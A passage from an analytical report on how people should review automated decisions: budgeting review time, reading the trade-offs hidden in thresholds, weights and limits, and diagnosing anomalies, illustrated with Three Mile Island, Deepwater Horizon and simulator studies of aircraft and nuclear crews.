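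Chiodo and colleagues argue that every extra point of interaction lets the person bring in human values and see more of how the machine reaches its result, so they think involved interaction has the greatest potential to protect the people affected. They read EU data-protection law as generally forbidding trivial monitoring for decisions with legal effects. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure how much harm each arrangement prevents. They also leave out human choices made during development, so they don't compare approving outputs with reviewing goals.

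Human involvement can fail badly. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while an employee sat at the wheel to take over if needed. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but gave its first warning only 0.2 seconds before. The employee had had nothing to do for 19 minutes and was looking down. Criminal and civil liability fell on the employee.

Approving every output also takes a lot of people. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the requirement as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the time needed to review each one, and C is the reviewers' total time. The company with 10,000 payments needs 21 people checking for eight hours a day. If it has only ten, each payment gets 29 seconds, and the checks will probably get worse. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that patent examiners who had less time per application searched less and granted more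 patents, and that those patents were less likely to be valid.

Some harms also can't be seen in single cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fairness between groups, which a reviewer has to judge across many decisions. Checking single payments can also miss a wrong goal, because a checker who compares each invoice with the new target will approve every early payment. Reading the syrup plant's valve records would miss a wrong goal in the same way. Case-by-case review doesn't always miss such errors, though, since the tribunals that rejected Robodebt's averaging were reviewing individual debts.

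The practical argument supports both approving some outputs and reviewing goals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) acknowledges that people who only set objectives and review overall performance see individual harm late, and recommends individual approval for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people. The moral argument is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on how many errors a person would catch. Anyone who accepts it should exempt prison sentences and refusals of life-saving treatment from the ranking, and give someone enough time to decide each one properly. But the moral argument doesn't justify having people approve 10,000 invoices a day.

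### Where the estimates are weakest

The 5% chance that the new target is wrong is a guess. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a standard statistical result to show how much evidence a better figure would take. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below q, someone has to check about 3/q cases and find no errors. Showing that fewer than 0.1% of payments are wrong would take about 3,000 clean checks, or 50 hours. Showing that fewer than 5% of target changes are wrong would take about 60 changes, all reviewed and found sound. At four changes a year, that is 15 years, and the business will have changed by then. Past records will also make the rate look too low, because they contain only the errors that somebody caught.

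Extreme losses cause a different problem, because a good record is very weak evidence about losses that are both rare and enormous. A £1 million fraud is hard to miss, so a company that has seen none in a year, or 3.65 million payments, can be fairly confident that the rate is below about one in 1.2 million. At that rate, checking every payment prevents at most £25 of losses an hour. But if the worst possible payment would lose £1 billion, the same clean year is consistent with preventing £25,000 an hour, far more than the target review is worth.

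The most serious weakness is that a wrong goal may never show up as an error. The example assumes that someone notices the bad target after 60 days. If the company judges its payment system by the discounts it collects, paying early will look like a success indefinitely. After a year the expected loss is £365,000, and each hour of review would have been worth over £9,000. It is safer to count the days until the next scheduled review of the target and assume that a decision with no review date will stand for years.

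### Ranking with ranges

Estimating a range for each input is more honest than choosing a single value, and the ranges are often enough to rank the decisions. The table below first sets every input to its lowest plausible value, then sets every input to its highest. Both cases assume that review averts half the loss, which a company would have to test on its own reviewers.

| Review | Inputs | Value per hour |
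|---|---|---|
| Every payment, for ordinary mistakes | 0.08–0.12% wrong, £40–£60 each | £1–£2 |
| Every payment, for £1 million frauds | One in 100 million to one in 1.2 million | £0.30–£25 |
| The new target | 1–10% chance of error, £1–£4 per payment, 30–120 days | £75–£12,000 |
| Only the 100 payments a day large enough to be £1 million frauds | Same fraud rate as above | £30–£2,500 |

The target review is worth more than checking every payment even if all its inputs are at their lowest, so ranking it above that check doesn't require better data. Its range overlaps with that of checking the 100 large payments. In such cases it helps to work out where the order would change, much as Lijo reports the price at which a decision changes instead of choosing a price for the reader. If the target review is worth £1,500 an hour, checking the large payments comes first only if more than one payment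 in two million is fraudulent, or nearly two a year. A manager may be able to judge whether that is plausible without knowing the rate.

Moderate errors in the inputs may not matter much. When Park and colleagues randomly shifted the scores behind their fixability estimates by up to 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, their ranking still beat the simpler one in 84% of trials. But a guess about a rare decision can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, a much larger error.

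If the order is still unclear, it is better to assume the higher error rate. In Lijo's mathematical model of someone checking an AI's drafts, trusting the AI ten times too much causes a loss nearly five times as large as trusting it ten times too little. Lijo also tested an AI reviewer on drafts with nine figures each. When the reviewer was told the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When it was told the rate was a tenth of that, it checked seven fewer figures per draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts.

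Making a review shorter also raises its value per hour. Checking only the 100 large payments takes 100 minutes a day instead of 167 hours and can catch the same frauds. It may be possible to shorten a long review of a goal decision in the same way. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, tried to predict the scores that reviewers gave to scientific papers, using an AI's assessment of ten aspects of each paper. Adding human judgements on three well-chosen aspects worked almost as well as adding all ten. The best aspects to ask about were those where human opinions varied in ways the AI's scores didn't predict and that variation affected the final score. For the new payment target, a reviewer might skip the arithmetic, which software can check, and spend the time on whether suppliers will keep offering the discounts.

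## Finding the trade-off inside a threshold, weight or limit

A decision about a system's goals may consist of a single number, such as "alert threshold: 0.05". Few people can tell whether that number is a good choice by looking at it. But choosing it means giving up some of one aim for another, and a reviewer can use fairly simple arithmetic to work out how much of one is given up for each gain in the other.

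### Thresholds

Suppose software estimates each patient's risk of a disease, and doctors treat everyone above some threshold. Treating a sick patient does an amount of good, B, and treating a healthy one does an amount of harm, H. Among patients whose risk is p, a share p are sick and the rest are healthy, so treating them does more good than harm when:

p × B > (1 − p) × H

Rearranging gives:

p ÷ (1 − p) > H ÷ B

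The right threshold is the risk at which the two sides are equal. A reviewer can also work backwards from an existing threshold to find the trade-off it implies. At 5%, the left side is 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 1/19, so the hospital is treating a missed case as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. At 10% the ratio is 9, and at 50% the two errors count equally. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, illustrate the 10% threshold with a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer.

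Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, calculate a threshold from the harms of missed cancers and unnecessary surgery, using a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is cancerous. They estimate that 95% of women with a missed cancer die or become severely ill, compared with 15% of those whose cancer is detected, so the benefit of detection (B) is 80 percentage points. Removing a benign tumour causes serious complications in 5% of women, so the harm of unnecessary surgery (H) is 5. The threshold is H ÷ (H + B) = 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or about 6%.

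They also report the model's accuracy at other thresholds, in a group where 41% of the women had cancer. For every 1,000 women, a 6% threshold would miss about 8 cancers and lead to about 230 unnecessary operations. A 31% threshold, which gives the fewest total errors, would miss about 49 cancers and lead to about 90 unnecessary operations. The higher threshold would spare about 140 women an unnecessary operation but miss about 41 more cancers, which is a worse result for anyone who accepts that one missed cancer outweighs 16 unnecessary operations.

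Working backwards from a threshold is valid only if the scores are accurate probabilities. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every prediction by ten. The software would still rank patients correctly, but it would give someone with a 40% risk a score of 4%. A 5% threshold on that score is really a 50% threshold on risk, so the ratio is 1 instead of 19.

The ratio also depends on the treatment. Suppose a drug prevents one heart attack in ten and gives 1% of the people who take it an equally serious side effect. Vickers and colleagues calculate that it is worth taking if the risk of a heart attack is 10% or more. If the drug prevented one heart attack in five, the threshold would be 5%, so a better drug can make an existing threshold wrong.

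### Net benefit and decision curves

People seldom agree on the exact ratio, but they may not need to. Net benefit counts the cases a policy detects and subtracts its false alarms, after converting them at the rate the threshold implies:

Net benefit = true detections − false alarms × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here, t is the threshold. Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical test for aggressive prostate cancer that catches 40% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of men without aggressive cancer. If 100 men in 1,000 have the cancer, the test finds 40 of them and raises 90 false alarms. Doing a biopsy on everyone finds all 100, but 900 of the biopsies are unnecessary. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 men.

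| Threshold | False alarms worth one detection | Use the test | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 35 | 53 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 17.5 | −125 | 0 |

A decision curve graphs the same calculation at every threshold, with one line for each policy. The highest line at a given threshold shows the best policy for someone whose values match that threshold. In this example, the test is best for anyone who thinks a missed cancer is between 2.25 and 13.5 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Two reviewers who put the ratio at 5 and 12 can therefore both approve the test without settling their disagreement. A reviewer who puts it at 19 should prefer a biopsy for everyone.

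### Cut-offs that look neutral

Many developers avoid deciding how to weigh missed cases against false alarms by choosing the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity. Sensitivity is the share of sick people a test catches, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that maximising this sum still implies a cost ratio between the two errors, set by how common the disease is.

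Suppose 250 people in 1,000 are sick. Catching one more of them raises sensitivity by 1/250, while one more false alarm lowers specificity by 1/750. The method therefore allows up to three false alarms to catch one more case. If 750 people were sick, one false alarm would weigh as much as three missed cases. Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist valuing a missed lung cancer differently in men and women because the disease is more common in men.

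The method can make sense in screening for a rare disease, where a false alarm leads only to a doctor's appointment. Smits objects mainly to its use as a default. The method remains common. *Machine learning-based early warning system for hemodynamic deterioration in cardiovascular ICU patients* (2026) calls the threshold this method produces the "Balanced" strategy, which could easily lead a reviewer to think nobody had made a trade-off.

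### Weights

Suppose the syrup plant's planning software chooses the production plan with the highest weighted score:

Score = 0.8 × output + 0.2 × quality

The software scores output from 0 (no syrup) to 1 (1,000 tonnes a month) and quality from 0 (ten spoiled batches) to 1 (none). It gives output a weight of 0.8 and quality a weight of 0.2, but the reviewer needs both the weights and the scales to work out the trade-off. An extra tonne adds 0.8 ÷ 1,000, or 0.0008, to the score, and a spoiled batch subtracts 0.2 ÷ 10, or 0.02. The software will therefore accept a spoiled batch in return for more than 25 extra tonnes of syrup.

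Now suppose that an engineer stretches the quality scale so that 0 means fifty spoiled batches. A spoiled batch then costs only 0.004, and the software will accept one for just over 5 tonnes. The weights are still 0.8 and 0.2, so a reviewer who checked only the weights would miss a fivefold change in the trade-off. The general rule is:

Exchange rate = (weight of B ÷ range of B) ÷ (weight of A ÷ range of A)

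For a simple weighted sum, this gives the number of units of A that the score treats as equal to one unit of B. The rate varies from point to point in a more complicated score, so the reviewer should ask for it at the levels where the system normally runs.

A scale can also change when somebody adds an option. *Assessment of Ultrasound-Controlled Diagnostic Methods for Thyroid Lesions and Their Associated Costs* (2025) scores ways of diagnosing thyroid cancer on accuracy and cost, and divides the cost of each method by the total cost of all the methods compared. Suppose accuracy and cost have equal weights and two tests cost €50 and €150. The more expensive test must score more than 0.5 higher on accuracy to win. If someone adds a third test at €800, the €150 test needs a lead of just over 0.1 to beat the €50 test, even if nobody would choose the third.

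### Limits

Economists call the gain from relaxing a constraint by one unit the constraint's shadow price. Skogestad's λ is a shadow price, used to calculate the loss from the backoff.

Suppose the syrup plant makes two products. A tonne of light syrup earns $30 and produces 1 cubic metre of wastewater, while a tonne of dark syrup earns $50 and produces 2. The tanks can hold 70 tonnes a day in total, and the managers have decided to release no more than 100 cubic metres a day into the river. The most profitable plan is 40 tonnes of light syrup and 30 of dark, which earns $2,700 and reaches both limits. If the managers allowed 101 cubic metres, the plant could replace one tonne of light syrup with one of dark and earn $2,720.

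The shadow price of the wastewater limit is therefore $20 per cubic metre. A reviewer who can't tell whether 100 is a sensible limit may still be able to judge whether keeping a cubic metre of wastewater out of the river is worth $20.

This shadow price holds only over a certain range. Above 140 cubic metres, all 70 tonnes are already dark syrup, so a looser limit earns nothing. The shadow price there is zero, which means the plant can keep the limit for free. Below 70, the plant can't fill its tanks, and each cubic metre costs $30.

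The calculation measures what the plant would gain from a looser limit but leaves out the harm to people downstream, which someone else has to estimate. A high shadow price doesn't justify breaking a legal limit or a promise, though it does indicate which limits managers will be most tempted to relax.

### Who should choose the exchange rate

Calculating a threshold from harms and benefits, as Wynants and colleagues do, requires figures that hospitals often don't have. In *Learning decision thresholds for risk stratification models from aggregate clinician behavior*, Patel, Steinberg and colleagues (2021) suggest inferring the threshold from what doctors already do. They examined the records of 4,705 patients without heart disease or diabetes who had a cholesterol test at Stanford between 2009 and 2013. Doctors prescribed a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, to 22.2% of them. The researchers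 calculated each patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease and fitted a curve showing how the chance of a prescription rose with that risk.

The curve reached 50% at a risk of 23.0%, where the doctors as a group were evenly split. This is close to the 20% that guidelines call high risk. The method is attractive because doctors treating actual patients have already had to consider side effects, costs, shortages and what the patients wanted.

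But the same curve can yield very different thresholds. Patel and colleagues also report a second threshold of 3.6%, the risk at which the chance of a prescription equals the overall rate of 22.2%. The first threshold implies that a missed case is about 3 times as bad as an unnecessary prescription, and the second about 27 times. They acknowledge that the second has no basis in decision theory and offer both as reference points.

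Patel and colleagues accept the objection that the method preserves existing habits, good or bad. Past practice may be out of date or biased against some patients, and software that copies it would make the bias official.

A threshold inferred from doctors' behaviour may not reveal their values either, because the behaviour may not follow the risk. Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, studied when to give hospital patients a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding. In their survey of 214 doctors, the median threshold for a high risk of a clot was 5%. In the records of 47,889 patients at the same group of hospitals, the risk at which doctors treated half of patients was 1.25%. Yet 61% of patients received the drug and only 26% had a risk of 1.25% or more, so at least a third of all patients received it while below the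 inferred threshold.

The other objection is that the threshold should reflect the patient's values. Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*, argue that building a fixed threshold into diagnostic software is ethically problematic because patients differ in how they weigh a missed disease against a false alarm.

Brodney, Valentine and colleagues (2021), in *Patient Preference Distribution for Use of Statin Therapy*, found that patients differ a great deal in whether they want a statin. They showed 304 adults their own ten-year risk, how much a statin would reduce it and the possible side effects. Among those with a risk of 5% or more, 55% wanted the drug, rising to 75% among those with a risk of 20% or more. Three major US guidelines set their thresholds between 7.5% and 12%, and as far as the researchers knew, none had drawn on patients'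 preferences. The participants were online volunteers making a hypothetical choice, and on average they got only slightly more than half of four factual questions right. Even so, a single threshold seems unlikely to suit them all.

Inferred thresholds are most useful as a check. If a supplier's default implies a ratio of 50 and the hospital's doctors have been acting as if it were 5, somebody should explain the difference before the hospital starts using the software, though the difference doesn't show which figure is wrong. When there is time to talk, doctors can tell patients their risk and let them choose, as Wynants and colleagues recommend. But an emergency alert needs one threshold for everyone. A service with too few places also needs one, because one patient's choice may take a place that another needs.

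### When staff are scarce

*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), a Columbia University paper, shows how the best threshold depends on the number of places available. In its example, 100 people each have a 10% chance of asking for care unprompted, or 60% if software flags them. The software ranks everyone perfectly by need, and places go at random to those who ask.

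If there are 40 places and the software flags the top 40 people, only 30 people ask for one, and the service reaches about 21 who need care. Flagging the top 60 fills every place and reaches 26 people who need it. If there are only 10 places, flagging 30 people is better than flagging 40, which lets people with less need take places from those with more. The loss is small in this example, since flagging 40 reaches 7.0 people in need and flagging 30 reaches 7.1.

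Places have a shadow price too. With 20 places, adding one more reaches an extra 0.71 of a person in need. With 40, it reaches an extra 0.4, and beyond 60 it reaches nobody else, because everyone who asks already has a place.

Chan and colleagues also ran a simulation based on sepsis alerts at eight hospitals in the NewYork-Presbyterian system. In the worst case, common ways of setting the threshold lost 40% of the benefit that the best threshold achieved. Their measure of benefit counts only the people in need who receive care, so unnecessary treatment lowers it only by taking up a place. Singh, Shah and Vickers adapt net benefit to limited resources in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, and their calculation still includes the harm of false alarms.

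If a hospital loses half its response team, the trade-off in its alert threshold changes even though the software stays the same. Wynants and colleagues similarly point out that a false alarm does more harm when there is a waiting list, because it delays someone else's treatment. The register entry for an alert threshold should record the staffing level it was based on, and a large cut in staff should trigger a new review.

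### The one-page statement

Reviewers can do most of this work faster if the person proposing a change does the arithmetic first. The proposer should give them one page listing the options, who gains, who loses, the exchange rate and the evidence. Brodney and colleagues describe a similar, earlier document, the "balance sheet" that David Eddy proposed for medical guidelines. It listed the outcomes of a treatment and its alternatives so that potential patients could say which they preferred.

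The example below uses the figures from Mittman and colleagues for a hospital that is considering lowering its risk threshold for giving the anti-clotting drug from 1.5% to 1.0%.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Options | At 1.5%, 14% of eligible patients get the drug, with 10.8 clots and 5.5 major bleeds per 1,000 patients. At 1.0%, 25% get it, with 10.2 clots and 5.7 bleeds. At 0.3%, all get it, with 8.5 clots and 6.6 bleeds. |
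| Who gains | About 6 patients in 10,000, who avoid a clot |
| Who loses | About 2 patients in 10,000, who have a major bleed, and many more who have injections they didn't need |
| Exchange rate | Three clots avoided for each extra bleed, and 290 more patients treated for each serious event avoided |
| Evidence | Predictions for 46,025 patients in one health system, combined with drug effects from clinical trials |

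The exchange rate between clots and bleeds is the line most likely to start a useful argument. Mittman and colleagues count a clot and a major bleed as equally harmful, which favours the lower threshold. Someone who thinks a bleed is more than three times as bad as a clot should reject the change. The 1.0% threshold also depends on cost, because it comes from a model that values a year of healthy life at $100,000. Ignoring cost, the same model would give a threshold of 0.3%.

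The options line needs the most care, because a proposer can make almost any change look moderate by placing it between two extremes. The line should always include the current setting and at least one alternative the proposer rejected. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* (2026) uses a good format, reporting the consequences per 1,000 patients at five fixed thresholds as well as the one its statistical method selected.

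When a system has no threshold or weight that a reviewer can read, the proposer has to find the exchange rate by testing what the system does. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a proposed label for medical AI that would record how a system handles a set of test cases involving value judgements. The results might show that the system's choices match those of most insurers but not those of most patients, which would belong in the lines on who gains and who loses.

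## Deciding what an anomaly means

A threshold determines when an alarm sounds, but someone still has to decide what the alarm means. Whether the plant keeps working towards its current goal depends on that decision. The syrup tank's two-second jump to 88 °C could come from a loose wire, a surge of steam or a steam valve that has started to stick. If it's a loose wire, the tank can keep running until an electrician arrives. If it's a surge, someone should check the batch. If the valve is sticking, the tank has to stop.

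A literature review by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission divides mental work in a control room into noticing, understanding (which includes working out what an anomaly means), deciding, acting and teamwork, and each can fail on its own.

Choosing the most likely explanation is not enough, because a less likely one may be far more expensive to ignore. Suppose stopping the tank for an hour costs the $230 it would have earned, and a sticking valve would ruin a $23,000 batch. Stopping to check is worthwhile when:

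chance the valve is sticking × $23,000 > $230

The break-even chance is 1%, so an operator who is 98% sure that the wire is loose should still stop the tank.

### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, began just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) reconstructed it almost minute by minute. Some water pumps stopped, pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to let out steam and water. After eight seconds the reactor shut down automatically, though its core went on producing some heat. The relief valve should have closed five seconds later, but it stuck open, and cooling water drained out for more than two hours.

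A light on the control panel showed that the power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut. They read the light correctly, but it depended on the command sent to the valve, not on the valve's position.

Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and added about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators judged how full the system was by the water level in a tank called the pressurizer. That level was rising, and they had learned never to let the system fill completely, because that would make its pressure hard to control. Less than five minutes into the accident, an operator switched off one emergency pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Water in the reactor soon began to boil. The steam pushed water into the pressurizer, so the level there kept rising while the system emptied.

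The explanation that won was that the system had too much water. Several readings contradicted it:

- Pressure was falling while the level rose, a combination that the plant's technical superintendent had never seen.
- The drain pipe beyond the relief valve was hot. One procedure gave 200 °F as the sign of an open valve, but the pipe was usually hot because a valve leaked slightly. The shift supervisor put the extra heat down to the relief valve having opened briefly. He remembered about 230 °F, but the recorded temperature reached 285 °F.
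- At 4:11 an alarm indicated high water in the sump at the bottom of the reactor building. The crew later switched off the sump's pumps without knowing where the water came from.
- Just after 5 a.m. the main cooling pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water. The crew feared damage and switched them off.

People managing the accident took these signs one at a time, but a valve stuck open would have explained them all.

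At about 6 a.m. Leland Rogers, the reactor supplier's site representative, joined a conference call. He recalled asking whether anyone had closed the backup valve, which could stop the leak. The operators closed it at 6:22 and the pressure began to rise. It is unclear whether his question prompted them. One operator credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, and also testified that the crew had run out of other ideas. Neither Rogers nor the supervisor had spent the night working from the original explanation.

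By then the damage had begun, and as much as two-thirds of the core was soon out of the water. Little radiation escaped, but the Commission estimated the cost at $1–2 billion. It concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps on.

A second reader would have needed to see the pressure, the pipe temperature and the sump level side by side, with their history since 4 a.m., and to know what the valve light measured. The control room displayed the reactor's pressure and temperature, which together meant the water was boiling, but no instrument showed this directly.

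### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig run by Transocean, was preparing to leave BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Cement at the bottom of the well had to keep out oil and gas, and only a negative pressure test could check it. In this test, the crew lowers the pressure inside the well below the pressure outside, closes the well and waits. If the pressure rises again, something is leaking in.

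The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling gives the readings in pounds per square inch (psi). The drill pipe and the kill line are two pipes that lead into the same well.

| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4:58 p.m. | Release pressure through the drill pipe | Falls only to 260 psi, then climbs to 1,262 |
| 5:26 p.m. | Release it again, after tightening a leaking seal | Falls to 0, then climbs to 773 |
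| 5:53 p.m. | Release it through the kill line | Falls to about 0, then climbs to 1,400 in the drill pipe |
| From 7:15 p.m. | Watch the kill line for 30 minutes | Kill line stays at 0, drill pipe stays at 1,400 |

The crew first attributed the pressure to a leaking seal around the drill pipe. The leak was real, and they could see the fluid level above it falling. But the pressure returned after they tightened the seal, so the leak could not be the whole explanation.

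The next explanation was a "bladder effect". According to three BP witnesses, a senior member of the Transocean crew said that heavy fluid above the seal was pressing down on it and squeezing the fluid below, and that this happened all the time. Transocean disputes their account, and the crew members most involved died that night. Every industry expert the investigators consulted said no such effect exists. Even if the effect were real, releasing the pressure would have eliminated it.

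Don Vidrine, BP's night-shift supervisor, kept talking about the 1,400 psi reading for so long that the crew found it funny. He asked for the second test, on the kill line. The two pipes should have shown the same pressure because both led into the same well. They didn't, perhaps because thick fluid had clogged the kill line or someone had closed a valve. The group accepted the reassuring reading and began replacing the heavy drilling mud above the well with lighter seawater. The well blew out that evening, killing 11 people and causing the largest offshore oil spill in US history. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also trace the accident to the decision to continue despite repeated warning signs in the test.

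BP's engineers in Houston could have challenged the bladder effect explanation, but there is no evidence that anyone on the rig called to ask them about it. One of them, Mark Hafle, phoned the rig for a progress report about an hour after the test, with its data on his screen. Vidrine told him there had been problems with the test but the crew had resolved them. Investigators found no sign that engineers onshore discussed the test further.

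A second reader would have needed to know what a successful test looks like. The second release produced about 15 barrels of fluid. A simple calculation would have predicted three to five, but nobody had done it. BP's instructions gave no criteria for passing and no plan for a failed test. The National Commission recommends that a test procedure state the expected pressures and volumes, the criteria for passing, and what to do about an abnormal reading.

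The Commission's investigators call the readings unambiguous. The US Chemical Safety Board is more forgiving in its *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 3* (2016), which points out that the crew had no figure to compare the first high reading with and no prior reason to suspect a problem. The two views are compatible, because the readings were clear only to someone who knew what to expect.

### Why the first explanation tends to win

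Fixation means holding on to a first explanation and fitting later evidence around it. The CSB describes a closely related problem at Macondo, confirmation bias, in which people unconsciously select evidence that supports what they already believe. An earlier pressure test had succeeded that day, though it could not check the cement at the bottom. The man said to have proposed the bladder effect had an excellent reputation. The job was also nearly over, and a supervisor of subsea equipment later said of that stage, "You are thinking ahead to your next job."

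Vidrine had also taken part in about 50 such tests and didn't know of one that had failed. But by the 3/q rule used earlier for error rates, 50 clean tests can't rule out a failure rate of up to 6%. The record would also look clean if earlier crews had explained away failed tests.

A growing number of separate explanations is a warning sign of fixation. On the afternoon of the Three Mile Island accident, hydrogen exploded inside the reactor building. People in the control room heard a thud and attributed it to a slamming ventilation damper. A chart recorded a spike in pressure, which they attributed to a possible instrument fault. Nobody recognised the explosion until late the next day. If a damper slams and a gauge fails once a day each, at random times, the chance that both happen in the same minute is 1 in 1,440.

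Alarm floods make it harder to notice such patterns. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes at Three Mile Island, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Reading 100 alarms at ten seconds each would take nearly 17 minutes, but the crew had cut the cooling water within five. One operator told the President's Commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. Important warnings can also go unread when there is no flood, as when staff at the trading firm Knight Capital ignored warning emails before its 2012 losses.

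The operators' trust in the valve light resembles automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight and other evidence too little. But they also overrode the emergency pumps, which had started automatically and were operating correctly, so telling them to trust machines less would have been poor advice. Teaching them what each instrument measured would have been more useful.

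Normalisation of deviance works over months or years. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase in her study of the space shuttle Challenger. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. In 1986, Challenger launched on a very cold morning, the seals failed, and the shuttle broke apart.

The hot drain pipe at Three Mile Island is a smaller example. The staff had got used to a leaking valve, so a pipe temperature of 200 °F no longer alarmed them. The water pumps probably stopped because water leaked into an air-controlled valve system, which had also happened at least twice before.

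### Crews in simulators

Accident investigators know the outcome, so the right explanation looks more obvious to them than it was at the time. Simulator studies partly avoid this problem by presenting several crews with the same unexpected event.

Besides the flight from Amsterdam described earlier, Woltjer and colleagues analysed how 12 airline crews handled the end of a long flight in a Boeing 747 simulator at the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR). A change in the wind forced the crews to abandon their landing. The autopilot then stopped following the heading they had set, and a bird strike knocked out one engine and damaged two others, which kept stalling until the crew reduced their thrust. Industry experts had listed seven things a crew should do about the engines, and checked which ones each crew did.

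The researchers looked closely at nine crews, chosen from the top and bottom of the range. The best crew did five of the seven things. It evaluated the problem, acted, evaluated again, acted again and then recapped. The worst crew, which did only one, acted immediately, then turned back towards the runway so early that it ran out of time to think. Another crew did two, after a long discussion that led to no decision. The researchers judged that three of the nine crews acted mainly on plans or predictions. Those three averaged 4.3 of the seven things, and the other six averaged 2.3.

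Thinking ahead didn't make crews slower. In the Amsterdam experiment, crews who later landed at Amsterdam spent the first five minutes after abandoning the flight differently from those who landed at Brussels: hands-on actions made up 48% of what they did, compared with 24% for the Brussels crews. Yet the high-scoring crews, who all went to Brussels, took considerably less time to gather information and choose an airport.

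The samples were small, choosing crews from the extremes exaggerates the contrast, and the researchers ran no statistical tests. They also measured how crews coped with a surprise more than whether the crews diagnosed it correctly.

Andersen (2018) looked more directly at diagnosis in *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios*. Andersen re-analysed simulations in which five crews of licensed nuclear operators faced situations that their procedures did not fully cover, and found signs of confirmation bias. Some crews also made errors by applying knowledge of their own plant to a simulated plant that worked differently. Five crews are too few to establish how common these errors are, but the results show that experience can lead operators to a wrong explanation.

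### A procedure for anomalies

These mechanisms suggest a procedure that doesn't depend on the crew noticing its own bias:

1. Put the system into a holding state that engineers have already judged safe.
2. Write down at least two explanations, including one in which the reading is correct.
3. Name an observation that would come out differently under each explanation, and make it.
4. Have someone outside the shift judge the result, and keep holding until they do.
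5. Put an expiry date on any ruling that the alarm was false.

A holding state doesn't always require stopping everything. For the syrup tank, it means shutting off the steam. At Macondo, it would have meant leaving the heavy mud in place, and at Three Mile Island, leaving the emergency pumps on.

Writing explanations down is useful mainly because it makes people work out what each one predicts. In both accidents, an observation that would have shown which explanation was right was either easy to make or already on record.

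| Case | Accepted explanation | Rival explanation | Observation that separates them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | The relief valve is shut and its pipe is still cooling | The valve is stuck open | Close the backup valve and see whether pressure recovers | It began to rise, over two hours into the accident |
| Deepwater Horizon | The bladder effect | Oil and gas are leaking in | Release the pressure and see whether it returns | It had already returned three times |

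The outside judge should see the readings before hearing the shift's explanation. Hafle had the data in front of him, but he also had Vidrine's assurance that the problem was over. The judge also needs the power to keep the system on hold, or the shift can simply ignore the judge's decision. BP didn't require its supervisors on the rig to get approval from shore before continuing.

A false-alarm ruling needs an expiry date because it changes how people treat every later alarm of the same kind. For the tank, the record might read:

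"At 14:02 the temperature read 88 °C for two seconds, and the steam shut off. The cause was either a loose wire or a surge of steam. A surge would show on the steam-flow meter, and the meter shows none, so the day engineer ruled it a loose wire. The ruling expires in ten days, or at the next reading above 83 °C."

The ten-day limit can come from a rough calculation. Suppose there is still a 2% chance that the ruling is wrong, and a wrong ruling would cost $500 a day. The expected loss is then $10 a day, which after ten days adds up to $100, the cost of another check. Ten days is therefore a sensible limit, but the ruling should lapse sooner if the reading recurs.

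Expiry dates also make tolerated faults harder to forget. If the ruling about the leaking valve at Three Mile Island had needed renewing, someone would have had to repair the valve or choose a new temperature to treat as a warning. Even the 230 °F that the supervisor remembered would have exceeded a limit of 220 °F.

If the procedure makes a plant stop for every minor anomaly, the plant will lose money and its staff will learn to avoid reporting anomalies. One ruling can cover repeated alarms with the same known cause, so that the outside judge sees only what existing rulings and procedures don't explain. The accidents and simulator studies make each step plausible, but they don't test the procedure as a whole.

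### When there is no time

An emergency often leaves no time to write down two explanations and phone an engineer before the first response, so people should choose that response in advance. The reactor at Three Mile Island shut down in eight seconds without anyone having to interpret what was happening. Operators can usually wait until the system is on hold to decide what the event meant and whether to resume.

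The crew at Macondo had plenty of time. They spent about three hours testing and discussing the pressure, while the mud was still holding back the oil and gas. Calling Houston before deciding whether to carry on would have delayed the job only slightly, even though the decision looked urgent.

Some systems cannot wait indefinitely. An aircraft with damaged engines, for example, has to land. But the better crews in the study by Woltjer and colleagues gained time, for instance by working through their checks before starting another approach, while the crew that turned early used up the time it had. A good emergency plan should therefore include ways to gain time as well as immediate actions.

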